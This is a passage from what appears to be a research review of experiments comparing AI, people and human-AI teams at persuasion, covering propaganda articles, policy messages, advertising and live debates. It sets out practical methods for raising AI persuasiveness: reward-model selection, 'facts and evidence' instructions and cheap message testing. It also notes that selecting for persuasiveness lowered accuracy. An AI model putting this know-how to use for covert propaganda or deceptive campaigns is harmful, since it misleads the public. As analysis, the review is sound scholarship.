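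On creation tasks, generative AI had largely lost its disadvantage and performed about as well alone as people did, whereas on decision tasks the AI was clearly ahead. Division of labour was associated with greater synergy, as the theory would suggest. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so this result (p = 0.031) could easily be due to chance. Crowdworkers, whom many experimenters recruit online, gained less from AI than other people did.

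Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 28 studies of creative tasks, with 8,214 participants, in *Generative AI and Creativity*. People with AI produced more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27), but most of this gain came from tasks such as thinking up products. For creative writing the gain was 0.05, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.51. Laypeople gained 0.65, while academics and business people gained nothing measurable. Ideas also became much less varied (−0.86), although only six comparisons measured this.

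AI alone did worse than people at creative writing, by 0.72, but this figure should be treated with caution. Of the 100 comparisons between AI and people across all tasks, 52 came from one paper and 12 from another paper on creative writing. Some of those 12 used weak models such as Alpaca and Dolly. Holzner and colleagues did not compare teams with AI alone, but they cite research in which adding people to AI-generated content produced no significant gain.

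### AI persuaders against human persuaders

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023), the first large meta-analysis of AI persuasion, combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. It had little to do with language models, and its "AI" included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. Overall, AI was as persuasive as people but less effective at changing participants' intentions. Many of the experiments tested how people react to a machine in a human role rather than whether a machine writes better arguments.

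Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, included only direct comparisons of language models with human communicators. They found 7 studies with 17,422 participants and 12 effect sizes. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The average difference was 0.02 in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

Because persuasive effects are usually small, this interval is too wide to show that models and people are equally persuasive. If readers' attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, the interval runs from about −1.2 to 2.3 points. If the human messages move readers 4 points, the average model could be anywhere from 30 per cent less persuasive than people to nearly 60 per cent more. A difference that is negligible by the usual conventions for g may therefore still matter to a campaign.

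The results also varied from study to study (I² = 76 per cent). Hölbling and colleagues found that none of the model, the topic or the format explained this variation by itself, but together they explained 82 per cent of it. In this combined analysis, AI's persuasiveness relative to people was 0.49 higher in conversations than in single messages, and it was also higher on health topics than on political ones.

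There are good reasons to distrust this result. The analysis estimates six numbers from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit noise. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. All the Claude results came from conversations and all the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 results from single messages, so only four GPT-4 results, from two papers, help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format. Conversations could plausibly persuade people more than single messages do, since a model can answer each objection as it comes up, but this meta-analysis is weak evidence for that. Its search ended in May 2025, so it doesn't include the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders.

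### What carries over to persuasive writing

The two sets of results can't be compared directly because their effect sizes are in different units. In the team meta-analyses, the unit of g mostly reflects how much the people doing the task differ from each other. In the persuasion meta-analysis, it reflects how much readers differ in their opinions, which is a lot whatever they have just read. A loss of 0.35 for teams therefore can't be converted into points of attitude change, and 0.35 being larger than 0.02 doesn't mean that choosing between a team and AI matters more than choosing between AI and a human.

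The two literatures also hardly overlap. Vaccaro and colleagues mention a study of pro-vaccination messages written with GPT-3 only as an example of research on attitudes towards AI tools. Hölbling and colleagues include the same study as a comparison of AI with people. Their seven studies also include Goldstein and colleagues' propaganda experiment, but they give no separate estimate for the human-AI teams in that experiment.

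The team results justify expecting by default that AI will help a weak writer, and that the same writer may well make a strong model's text worse. The results are much less useful when the person and model are about equally persuasive, because the expected result could then be either a gain or a loss. The average in Hölbling and colleagues' data suggests that people and models were about equally persuasive.

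## Experiments on political messages: people who prompt and select AI text

Two experiments on political text compared a person alone, a model alone and a simple human-AI team, and measured readers' opinions rather than their ratings of the writing. The person in the team improved the prompt or chose among the outputs, but did not edit them. Both experiments used models that are long out of date, so their results for AI alone are mostly of historical interest. Their evidence on what the person adds is probably less dated, since people are unlikely to have become much better at judging political messages since then.

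### Propaganda articles written with GPT-3

In December 2021, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults. Their study used six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each original, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style and length, and had it write three articles on each topic.

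| What people read | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all outputs | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, off-point outputs removed | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, edited instruction | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, edited instruction, best of three outputs | 52.7% |

The original propaganda is the human-alone condition, so a team must exceed 47.4 per cent to show synergy. The unselected GPT-3 articles are close to an AI-alone condition, although the model had some of the propagandists' sentences to work from.

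Discarding the two off-point articles out of 18 raised average agreement by 2.1 points. Because every topic counted equally, those two must have scored about 19 points below the others on their topics. The average GPT-3 article raised agreement by that much compared with no article, so the discarded articles had almost no effect. Current models seldom stray from the point in a 200-word article, so this kind of curation helps less now.

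For the edited instruction, the researchers stated the claim in plain English and corrected the language of the example articles. Agreement was 2.9 points higher than with the original instruction. But the survey asked readers about that same plain statement, so the model had in effect been given the survey question in advance. Goldstein and colleagues recognised that their method might favour GPT-3, so they also asked readers about credibility and writing style, and GPT-3 did at least as well as the originals on both. These results are somewhat reassuring about the articles, but they don't show how much of the 2.9-point increase came from better English.

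With either kind of help, GPT-3 scored one or two points below the original propaganda, a gap that could be due to chance. Only the last row of the table exceeds 47.4 per cent. That row reports the "best" output on each topic, meaning the one with the highest agreement in the survey itself, so it was chosen after the results were known rather than by a curator.

Picking the best of three articles this way inflates the score, because the top score usually reflects a little luck as well as quality. If the readers were spread evenly over the 42 articles, each article had about 390 readers and a standard error of about 2.5 points. The best of three beat the average by 6.3 points, which by the selection formula implies a standard deviation of about 7.4 points in the measured scores and 7 in the true effects. By this rough estimate, luck accounts for only about 0.7 of the 6.3 points.

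The remaining gain depends on how well the curator can predict which article will work. A curator whose judgements correlated at 0.3 with the true effects would gain about 1.8 points and reach 48.2 per cent. At a correlation of 0.1, the gain would be 0.6 points, leaving the team just short of the original propaganda. The 52.7 per cent is therefore a slightly inflated upper bound on what choosing among three drafts could achieve.

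### Lay people choosing among AI messages

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, studied people who selected AI-written messages. In late 2022 they collected 50 messages by GPT-3 supporting a public smoking ban and 50 by GPT-3.5 supporting an assault weapons ban. Lay people wrote another 50 on each topic, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive. For each topic, 300 other people each read five randomly drawn AI messages and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade. All the people who wrote or selected messages supported the policy.

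The table gives the effect of each kind of message on support for the policy, in points on a 0–100 scale, compared with a text on an unrelated subject. The 95 per cent intervals are in brackets.

| Message | Smoking ban (1,203 participants) | Assault weapons ban (2,016 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) |
| AI alone | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) |
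| AI message chosen by a person | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) |

Across both studies, the chosen messages moved readers 0.94 points further than randomly selected AI messages (interval −0.01 to 1.88) and 0.56 points further than the human messages (interval −0.94 to 2.06). The first result suggests an advantage, but the second is compatible with anything from a modest loss to a larger gain, so the experiment doesn't establish synergy.

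The estimated gain of 0.94 points is also too imprecise to show much about the curators' skill. By the selection formula, choosing one of five drafts gains r × s × 1.16, where r is the accuracy of the curator's judgement and s is the spread of the drafts' true effects. If the AI messages varied as much, relative to their average effect, as the campaign advertisements in Hewitt and colleagues' archive, s is about 1.4 points and a perfect curator would gain 1.6. A gain of 0.94 would then imply an r of nearly 0.6, which would be impressive. But the interval includes both 0 and 1.6, so the data are consistent with anything from random guessing to perfect judgement.

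If r is about 0.1, the true gain is about 0.16 points. An experiment would need roughly 110,000 readers across the two conditions to detect a difference that small four times out of five.

Selecting messages may also have been the wrong task for people. Readers of the AI messages thought the authors were better informed, more logical and less angry, while readers of the human messages thought the authors used more vivid storytelling. The human messages also used "I" and similar words far more often. These seem to be complementary strengths that a team could combine, but curators could only choose among AI drafts, and neither experiment had an editor who could add a personal story to one.

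### Why judgement adds so little

The most likely reason for a small gain from curation is the poor judgement that Broockman and colleagues found in both professionals and laypeople. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65 per cent of the professionals had worked in politics for more than a decade. Even those who considered themselves experts on the issue did no better.

Bai and colleagues' curators may have had an easier task in one respect. Broockman and colleagues' messages were only a couple of sentences long, which gives a curator less to base a judgment on than a message of 200 or 300 words.

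There is also evidence that experts can do better. *Academics are more specific, and practitioners more sensitive, in forecasting interventions* (Chu et al., 2024) compared 14,076 forecasts with the results of an experiment on 32,059 people that tested ways to strengthen democratic attitudes, for example by reducing support for partisan violence. Academics and practitioners both forecast the results more accurately than the public. Practitioners were better at identifying the most effective interventions, and academics at identifying the least effective.

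If the same holds for messages, the person choosing among drafts should be good at spotting failures when the model sometimes writes very bad ones, and good at spotting the best draft when all of them are competent. But these interventions probably varied much more than drafts of a single message do, and it's easier to rank things that differ a lot.

Several poor judges may be better than one, and Goldstein and colleagues mention that propagandists could crowdsource the selection. Stafford reports in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that the professionals in Broockman and colleagues' study didn't agree with one another either. If each of 25 curators has an r of only 0.1 and their errors are independent, their average rating has an r of about 0.45. But the errors won't be fully independent, and averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone makes.

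### Testing instead of judging

Campaigns that can't predict which message will work can measure each message's effect instead. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code hundreds of campaign advertisements for features such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts, and found that almost none of these consistently predicted an advertisement's effect. Features that seemed to work in the 2018 races often failed in 2020, which may partly explain why experience helps professionals so little.

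Their simulations suggest that testing advertisements can gain a campaign many more votes. They assume that a campaign without testing pays $200 in advertising for each vote it gains. A campaign with $1 million would gain 5,000 votes without testing and about 1,600 more with it. With $5 million, it would gain 25,000 votes and about 15,000 more with testing. The richer campaign benefits more because it can afford to test more and then show the best advertisement to more people. The simulations also assume that an advertisement that does 50 per cent better in a survey does 50 per cent better in the field, which nobody has properly checked.

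In these simulations, producing an advertisement costs $15,000 and testing it costs $2.50 per person. A language model makes written drafts almost free, so nearly all of the money can go on testing. Judging by the precision of Bai and colleagues' second study, testing each draft on about 330 readers would give a standard error of half a point for its effect. Testing five drafts would cost about $4,000. If the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as assumed above, choosing the draft that tests best would gain about 1.5 points, compared with 0.16 for a curator with an r of 0.1.

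A national campaign can easily afford $4,000, but someone who writes a different message to every recipient can't test each one and has to rely on their own judgement or a model's.

### Models as curators

Models may already be better than people at predicting how an audience will respond. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 measured effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters'. The study has since appeared in Nature. Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, cautions that simulated respondents are not a direct substitute for real people.

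Using 0.85 in the selection formula would be a mistake, because the 476 effects come from experiments on many different subjects. A model can achieve a high correlation across them by predicting that some kinds of treatment work better than others. Choosing among five drafts that argue for the same policy requires much finer distinctions, and the correlation there could be far lower.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where they automated the curator's job of selecting text. They trained a reward model (a model that scores text) on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. Another model discussed politics with British adults and generated at least 12 candidates for each reply, from which the reward model chose one.

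Selection by the reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 points with open-source models, but by only about 0.63 with commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies varied less, which left the reward model less to choose from. If so, s in the formula was smaller, and people selecting from the same models' replies would also have less variety to choose from.

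Selecting for persuasiveness reduced accuracy. With the open-source models, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. A human curator might prevent this, which would matter to a health agency but perhaps not to a propagandist.

Developers can also train the persuading model itself, though the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found no significant gain in persuasion from fine-tuning models on successful conversations. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) did find one, with average attitude change rising from 0.103 to 0.178 after a model already trained on conspiracy material was trained further on persuasive texts. A third stage, which trained the model to produce the preferred of two responses, brought no supported gain. One possible reason is that people don't always prefer the response that changes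 their minds, whereas the reward model learned from measured changes of opinion.

Automatic selection makes synergy harder to achieve, because a human curator then has to improve on the draft the selector picks rather than on a random one.

### Better instructions

Choosing the instruction can matter as much as choosing among outputs. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared eight instructions. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some instructions based on established persuasion techniques, including moral reframing (arguing from the audience's own values), did worse than the simple one. Someone who knows the research on persuasion could therefore make the model less persuasive by telling it which technique to use.

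A person also only has to write a good general instruction once. After that, anyone can copy it, and it becomes part of the standard instruction in the AI-alone condition. Instructions that depend on the particular case, such as those based on a campaigner's knowledge of a town, are harder to copy, and none of these experiments tested them.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested whether partisan role-play made GPT-4 more persuasive. They had it write as a committed Democrat or Republican, without naming a party, and showed the messages to 4,955 Americans in late 2023. The topics were vaccine mandates, deportations and whether American elections are rigged. Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were 1.2 points more persuasive than ordinary GPT-4 messages when they argued for a position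 and 1.3 points less persuasive when they argued against it, but neither difference was statistically significant. Readers identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46 per cent of the time, so poor imitation may explain the result.

### Professionals against GPT-4

The role-play experiment also included messages written by professionals, although it had no team condition. Eight political consultants wrote 18 messages from the same basic request that GPT-4 received. Ordinary GPT-4 messages beat theirs by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and by 2.4 when arguing against one.

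All eight consultants were Democrats, and GPT-4's advantage came almost entirely from right-leaning messages, on which it led by 3.4 to 6.3 points. On left-leaning messages, the difference ranged from 0.1 points in the consultants' favour to 1.5 points in GPT-4's and was never statistically significant. The consultants' right-leaning messages were as long as their others, so they don't seem to have put less effort into them. More likely, they were worse at arguing for things they didn't believe.

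This suggests that a professional's skill may be tied to a cause or an audience. A consultant who edited a GPT-4 draft written for the other side would probably have made it worse. When writing for their own side, the consultants were about as persuasive as the model, and in theory a team has the best chance of beating both its members when they are about equally good. A condition in which the consultants edited GPT-4's messages would have tested this directly.

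The consultants may also have written less persuasively than they can. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that professionals often work in groups, spend weeks on a message and seldom write in this format. Each position had three messages, so one unusually good or bad text could considerably change a result.

A newer comparison also favours AI but is harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 in August 2025. On immigration, conversations with the models shifted opinion by 0.203 scale points on average, 50 per cent more than the 0.135 points for a human campaign message. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive, respectively, in conversation than in a written message. The conversational format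 could therefore explain the whole difference, and the models might have had no advantage over a person who could also hold a conversation.

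## Experiments on advertising and sales: professionals working with AI

Marketing researchers have tested having people edit a model's text, which nobody did in the experiments on political messages. One group has tested a team in which AI and people handle different stages of a sale. The researchers mostly measured ratings and clicks rather than changes of opinion, but some ran their advertisements on real social media.

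### Editing in both directions

Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *People's Perceptions (and Bias) Toward Creative Content generated by AI*, compared professional writers and ChatGPT-4, each working alone, with teams in which one edited the other's draft. The subjects were five products, such as an air fryer, and five harmless causes, such as hand-washing. Ten professional writers from a large consulting firm each wrote one text without AI, then another on a different subject after seeing a draft by ChatGPT-4. ChatGPT-4 got nearly the same instructions and wrote about each subject twice, once from scratch and once after seeing a professional's text. Every text had to be under 100 words.

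About 1,200 people then judged the texts, each seeing only one of the four kinds. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how satisfied they would be with the text if they were the seller. They also said how much of a $1,000 budget they would pay to use it. Some knew nothing about who had written the texts, and others knew only that AI might have been involved.

| Who wrote the text | Satisfaction, authorship not mentioned | Typical offer, authorship not mentioned | Satisfaction, AI mentioned as a possibility |
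|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.93 | $100 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 5.29 | $125 | 5.12 |
| Team: professional revises AI draft | 4.95 | $99 | 4.99 |
| Team: AI revises professional's draft | 5.23 | $128 | 5.23 |

The offers are geometric means, which keep a few very high bids from dominating the average.

Neither human-AI team outperformed ChatGPT alone. When readers knew nothing about authorship, the professionals' revisions of ChatGPT's drafts scored 0.34 points below those drafts, and about the same as what professionals wrote without AI. ChatGPT's revisions of the professionals' drafts scored about the same as what it wrote from scratch. The score depended on who wrote last, as if the second writer had replaced most of the first one's work. In an advertisement for an emergency kit, for example, ChatGPT's revision of the professional's text opens with exactly the same sentence as the advertisement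 it wrote alone.

The gap between the two teams was 0.44 points smaller for products than for causes. Since the overall gap was 0.28 points, it must have been about 0.5 points for causes and close to zero for products. Zhang and Gosline's explanation is that the professionals kept more of ChatGPT's wording in product advertisements because these consist largely of standard description.

Readers who knew that AI might be involved preferred the professionals' revisions to the professionals' unaided work, which is augmentation. They also rated ChatGPT's revisions 0.11 points above its unaided work (p = 0.08), but the other readers rated the same revisions 0.06 points below it, so this is little evidence of synergy.

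The experiment has serious limits. Each professional contributed one text to each condition, so one or two unusually good or bad texts could move an average noticeably. They all wrote without AI first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the revisions. The reported p-values also make the results look more certain than they are. They roughly match what one gets by treating some 1,000 ratings of each kind of text as independent, but only about 100 people gave those ratings, ten each, and a person who rates one advertisement generously will probably rate the next one generously too.

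The task also gave the professionals little chance to use their expertise. They wrote for a general audience, worked from the same product description as ChatGPT, and had little room to add anything in under 100 words. The experiment also didn't measure whether people bought an air fryer or washed their hands more often. The result is good evidence that professionals can fail to benefit from a good draft, but it doesn't show that they would do so when writing for a client and an audience they had known for years.

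### The same comparison on social media

*Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT-Aided Ads* (He, Huang and Meng) tested all three conditions with real social media users. In May 2023, 134 employees of a Chinese company wrote posts advertising a new shampoo, half of them with ChatGPT-4. ChatGPT-4 also wrote posts alone from the same briefing. The researchers then paid to show 353 of these posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, where each appeared about 48,000 times.

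About 0.25 per cent of these appearances led to a response, such as a like, a comment or a click, or about 120 per post. The team's posts averaged about three more responses than the employees' and about one more than ChatGPT's, and chance could explain both differences. The margins of error are fairly narrow, and the team's true result probably lies between 4 per cent fewer responses than ChatGPT alone and 6 per cent more.

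That rules out a large synergy in responses, though responses may not be a sensitive measure of writing. Adding a picture to a post increased responses by about 74, far more than any change of author did, and many responses were clicks to expand a post, which people make before reading all of it. He and colleagues therefore had 1,055 people read and rate the posts in a survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, the employees scored 3.62, the team 3.69 and ChatGPT 3.68, so the team was no better than ChatGPT among attentive readers either.

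The team did score highest when the survey told readers who had written each post. Its score rose to 3.87, against 3.79 for ChatGPT and 3.77 for the employees, and both differences were statistically significant. The posts had not changed, so readers must have rated the team's higher because they liked the idea of a person and an AI working together. Zhang and Gosline found a similar but smaller effect in favour of text labelled as a human expert's, and no penalty for text labelled as AI's. An advertiser willing to lie about who wrote a text could use whichever label works best.

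On Weibo, a label crediting ChatGPT alone raised responses by 48 per cent, and one crediting a human-ChatGPT collaboration raised them by 31 per cent. He and colleagues attribute this mostly to curiosity, because the labels increased clicks to expand the post but did not increase likes. ChatGPT was a novelty in the summer of 2023, and I doubt such a label would attract many clicks now.

### Working with an AI agent or another person

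Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran a much larger experiment that compared two kinds of team. Of the 2,310 Americans who completed it, some worked with another person and the rest with an AI agent. Because nobody worked alone and no condition used AI alone, the experiment cannot show augmentation or synergy.

Participants had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an advertisement. Ju and Aral excluded sessions in which a human partner dropped out, leaving a sample of 2,234. Other people rated the advertisements from 1 to 7, and about 2,000 of them then ran on the social network X.

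| Outcome | Human-AI pairs compared with human-human pairs |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per person | 50% more |
| Rated text quality | 0.33 points higher |
| Rated image quality | 0.13 points lower |
| Rated likelihood of clicking | No clear difference |
| Click-through rate on X | No clear difference |

The 50 per cent productivity gain is per worker. A human-human pair contains two workers, so a person with an agent made about three-quarters as many advertisements as two people did together. Two people who have to agree on every headline may also make fewer advertisements than they would separately, so some of the gain could be due to human pairs slowing each other down rather than to AI helping.

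The advertisements on X appeared about 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks, a rate of about 0.15 per cent. Each extra point of text quality was associated with a rise of 0.007 percentage points in that rate, so the human-AI pairs' lead in text quality would add about two clicks to the roughly 150 per 100,000 appearances. Better images were associated with cheaper clicks, but the human-human pairs' lead in image quality was worth only about four cents a click. The simpler explanation for the similar results in the field is that both advantages were tiny, though Ju and Aral say that they offset each other.

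The human-AI pairs also wrote advertisements that were more alike, especially when the person left more of the writing to the agent. This similarity gives an advertiser less to gain from testing many versions.

### Newer field experiments

Field experiments published in 2025 and 2026 involve larger campaigns and more specialised models, but they don't isolate the effect of editing. Reisenbichler, Reutterer and Schweidel (2026), in *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising*, come closest to showing synergy. They ran advertisements beside search results for an IT company and a business school. Their system collects the most common words on the highest-ranked pages for a search and on the advertiser's own page, then makes a language model more likely to use them. With a person involved, the system outperformed both human writers and standard models such as GPT-4.

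This isn't strictly synergy, because the team used a different model from the one that worked alone. Measuring what the person added would require comparing the team with the same tailored system running without a person. The tailored model was a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that writes far worse than GPT-4, so the system's success must owe a lot to its information about what people were searching for. Some of that information may have helped by improving the advertisements' positions rather than by persuading readers, since search engines give more relevant advertisements better positions. Those positions can also cost more per click.

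Meta has tested whether a better model improves the results of advertisers who write with AI. Its advertising tool offers businesses variations of text they have written. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers that compared two versions of the tool's model. One was trained to imitate good advertisements, and the other was also trained on how well past advertisements performed. The second version raised the click-through rate by 6.7 per cent. The reported p-value of 0.03 implies a confidence interval from about 1 to 13 per cent, so the true gain could be quite small.

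Both versions worked with text that a person had written, so the trial measures the value of a better AI partner, not that of the person. It does show one way that the performance of AI alone can improve, since Meta can train a model on the results of far more campaigns than a copywriter sees.

*LLM-Generated Ads* compares advertisements made by AI alone with advertisements made by people. People chose the AI's advertisements 51.1 per cent of the time when the advertisements targeted readers' personality traits, which is indistinguishable from an even split, and 59.1 per cent of the time when they used general principles of persuasion. Neither comparison included a human-AI team. The 2023 experiments by Zhang and Gosline and by He and colleagues are still more useful as evidence on editing than any of these newer ones.

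### Who should have the last word

Zhang and Gosline's professionals would have scored 5.29 if they had handed back ChatGPT's text unchanged, so rewriting it lowered their scores. The instructions probably encouraged rewriting, since they presented the draft as something to edit or take ideas from, and a professional may feel that handing it back untouched isn't doing the job. The scores don't necessarily mean that the AI should have the last word, because a person with the last word can also leave a draft alone.

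Ju and Aral's participants also made the final decision on what to submit, because the agent couldn't submit anything. Even so, they made 62 per cent fewer edits to the text than people with a human partner did, and their text was rated higher. Those who left more of the writing to the agent also produced better text, but this is only a correlation. People who are comfortable with AI may both delegate more and give better instructions.

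The benefit of working with a language model may depend on who writes first. In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) had experts and non-experts write advertising copy with and without a model, and counted the clicks their advertisements received on social media. The model served either as a "ghostwriter" that did most of the writing or as a "sounding board" that commented on what the person had written. Ghostwriting brought no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse, which Chen and Chan attributed to anchoring on the model's draft. The sounding board improved the non-experts' advertisements.

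These results suggest that people should write down their own ideas before seeing the model's. They don't support taking the final decision away from people, because someone who gets comments on their own draft still decides what to do with them. Zhang and Gosline's better team also started with a human draft, but this is weak support for writing first because ChatGPT may have used little of the draft.

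These experiments can't measure a person's value as a safeguard, because an editor of air fryer advertisements has little serious harm to prevent. For short, low-risk copy, it might make sense for the person to supply the ideas, let the model write the final version, and then reject it or correct errors without polishing the style. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

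### Whether experts or novices gain more

Chen and Chan found that novices gained more than experts. When they used the model as a sounding board, their advertisements became more similar in content to the experts'. The novices apparently got advice from the model that an experienced copywriter wouldn't need. Similarly, Holzner and colleagues' meta-analysis of creative tasks found that laypeople gained a good deal from AI, while professionals gained nothing measurable.

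Telephone sales gave the opposite result. *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studied a telemarketing company that sold credit cards. The work was divided in advance between an AI chatbot, which opened each call with a script to find out whether the customer was interested, and a human agent, who then tried to make the sale.

The experiment covered 40 agents and 3,144 customers. According to the Fox School of Business, where one of the researchers works, agents with AI assistance answered 2.33 times as many questions outside their script, and their customers took a card at almost twice the rate. The more skilled agents benefited most. In interviews, they said they used the harder conversations to develop new sales scripts, while beginners said they felt overwhelmed.

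The two results differ because the AI handled different parts of the work. Chen and Chan's model helped with the skilled part, where novices are weakest. The telemarketing chatbot took over the easy part and left people with more of the hard part, where experience helps.

Suppose an experienced agent sells to 20 of every 100 interested customers and a beginner to 5. If AI screening lets each of them speak to 200 interested customers instead of 100, the experienced agent makes 20 more sales and the beginner 5 more. If AI coaching instead raises anyone below 15 sales per 100 customers to that level, the beginner makes 10 more sales and the experienced agent none. Which agent benefits more can also depend on whether gains are measured in sales or percentages, since screening doubles both agents' sales but gives the experienced agent four times as many extra sales. Reaching more customers can't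 fully explain the real agents' results, because the skilled ones also improved more at answering unexpected questions.

We can't tell from either experiment whether experts or novices are more likely to achieve synergy. Chen and Chan compared people with and without a model, and the telemarketing chatbot only followed a script and never tried to sell a card by itself. A current language model could also attempt the sale, and the experienced agents' advantage would then depend on whether they could outsell it.

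## Experiments in live conversation: AI against expert persuaders

In a live chat, the other party can object, change the subject or leave, and the persuader has a minute or two to reply. A person working with a model has far less time to read, choose and edit than a copywriter does. Nobody seems to have measured how persuasive a human-AI team is in this setting. Experimenters have compared people with AI, and the largest of these studies includes two conditions that help predict how a team would do.

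Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, its odds of bringing them closer to its side were 81.7 per cent higher than a human debater's. Without those facts, its lead was smaller and could have been due to chance. Odds make the difference sound larger than it is. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than the human in 64.4 per cent of debates, according to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*. Human debaters who received the same facts hardly benefited. The human debaters were ordinary participants assigned a side at random, so GPT-4's lead over them is weak evidence about how it would compare with professionals.

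### Lay people, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against much stronger opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (published June 2026, revised November 2026). In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes.

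The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the policy conversations, they were all told to focus on information, the approach that had worked best in earlier experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

| Human persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | Recruited online | 8.2 |
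| Selected lay people | 87 | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 career conversations, and a week to prepare the issues | 5.9 |

Experts competed for £1,000 bonuses, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. The leads in the table come from an analysis that pools the experiments. In their own experiment alone, the debaters trailed the AI models by 6.0 points (interval 4.6 to 7.4). The canvassers moved people 6.9 points, a little over half as far as AI did.

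Because there were so many human persuaders, these results depend much less on a few good or bad performers than the earlier comparison of GPT-4 with eight political consultants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The best person moved people an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the first two experiments. That method pulls extreme estimates towards the average, but the unadjusted estimates don't reveal any unusually good persuaders either. Only 3 of 318 were significantly above AI's, when chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as persuasive as AI.

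Among people who initially disagreed with the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

The fourth experiment measured donations, because attitude change doesn't always lead to action. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6.0 percentage points more than the canvassers did, so much of its lead came from larger gifts. The sums were small, and the canvassers had to type, which is presumably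 not how they usually raise money.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters used a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments in their conversations. Until then, they had received no feedback on how persuasive they were.

Coaching improved the debaters' results by an estimated 1.0 point, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so it may have had no effect. The coached debaters moved people 9.7 points, the best result of any human group, but still trailed AI by 4.1 points. Their average reply grew from 54 to 59 words and took 110 seconds, up from 95, so they hadn't become faster.

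A coached debater still counts as a human alone, because the model doesn't shape the text. The result is evidence about how much of AI's skill people can learn, and these debaters apparently learned little. An AI negotiation coach worked better in *ACE* (Shea, Kallala and colleagues, 2024), where its feedback between two rounds improved people's performance. It looked for particular bargaining mistakes, which people can simply stop making. Elite debaters probably make few elementary mistakes, and coaching can't do much to make them type faster.

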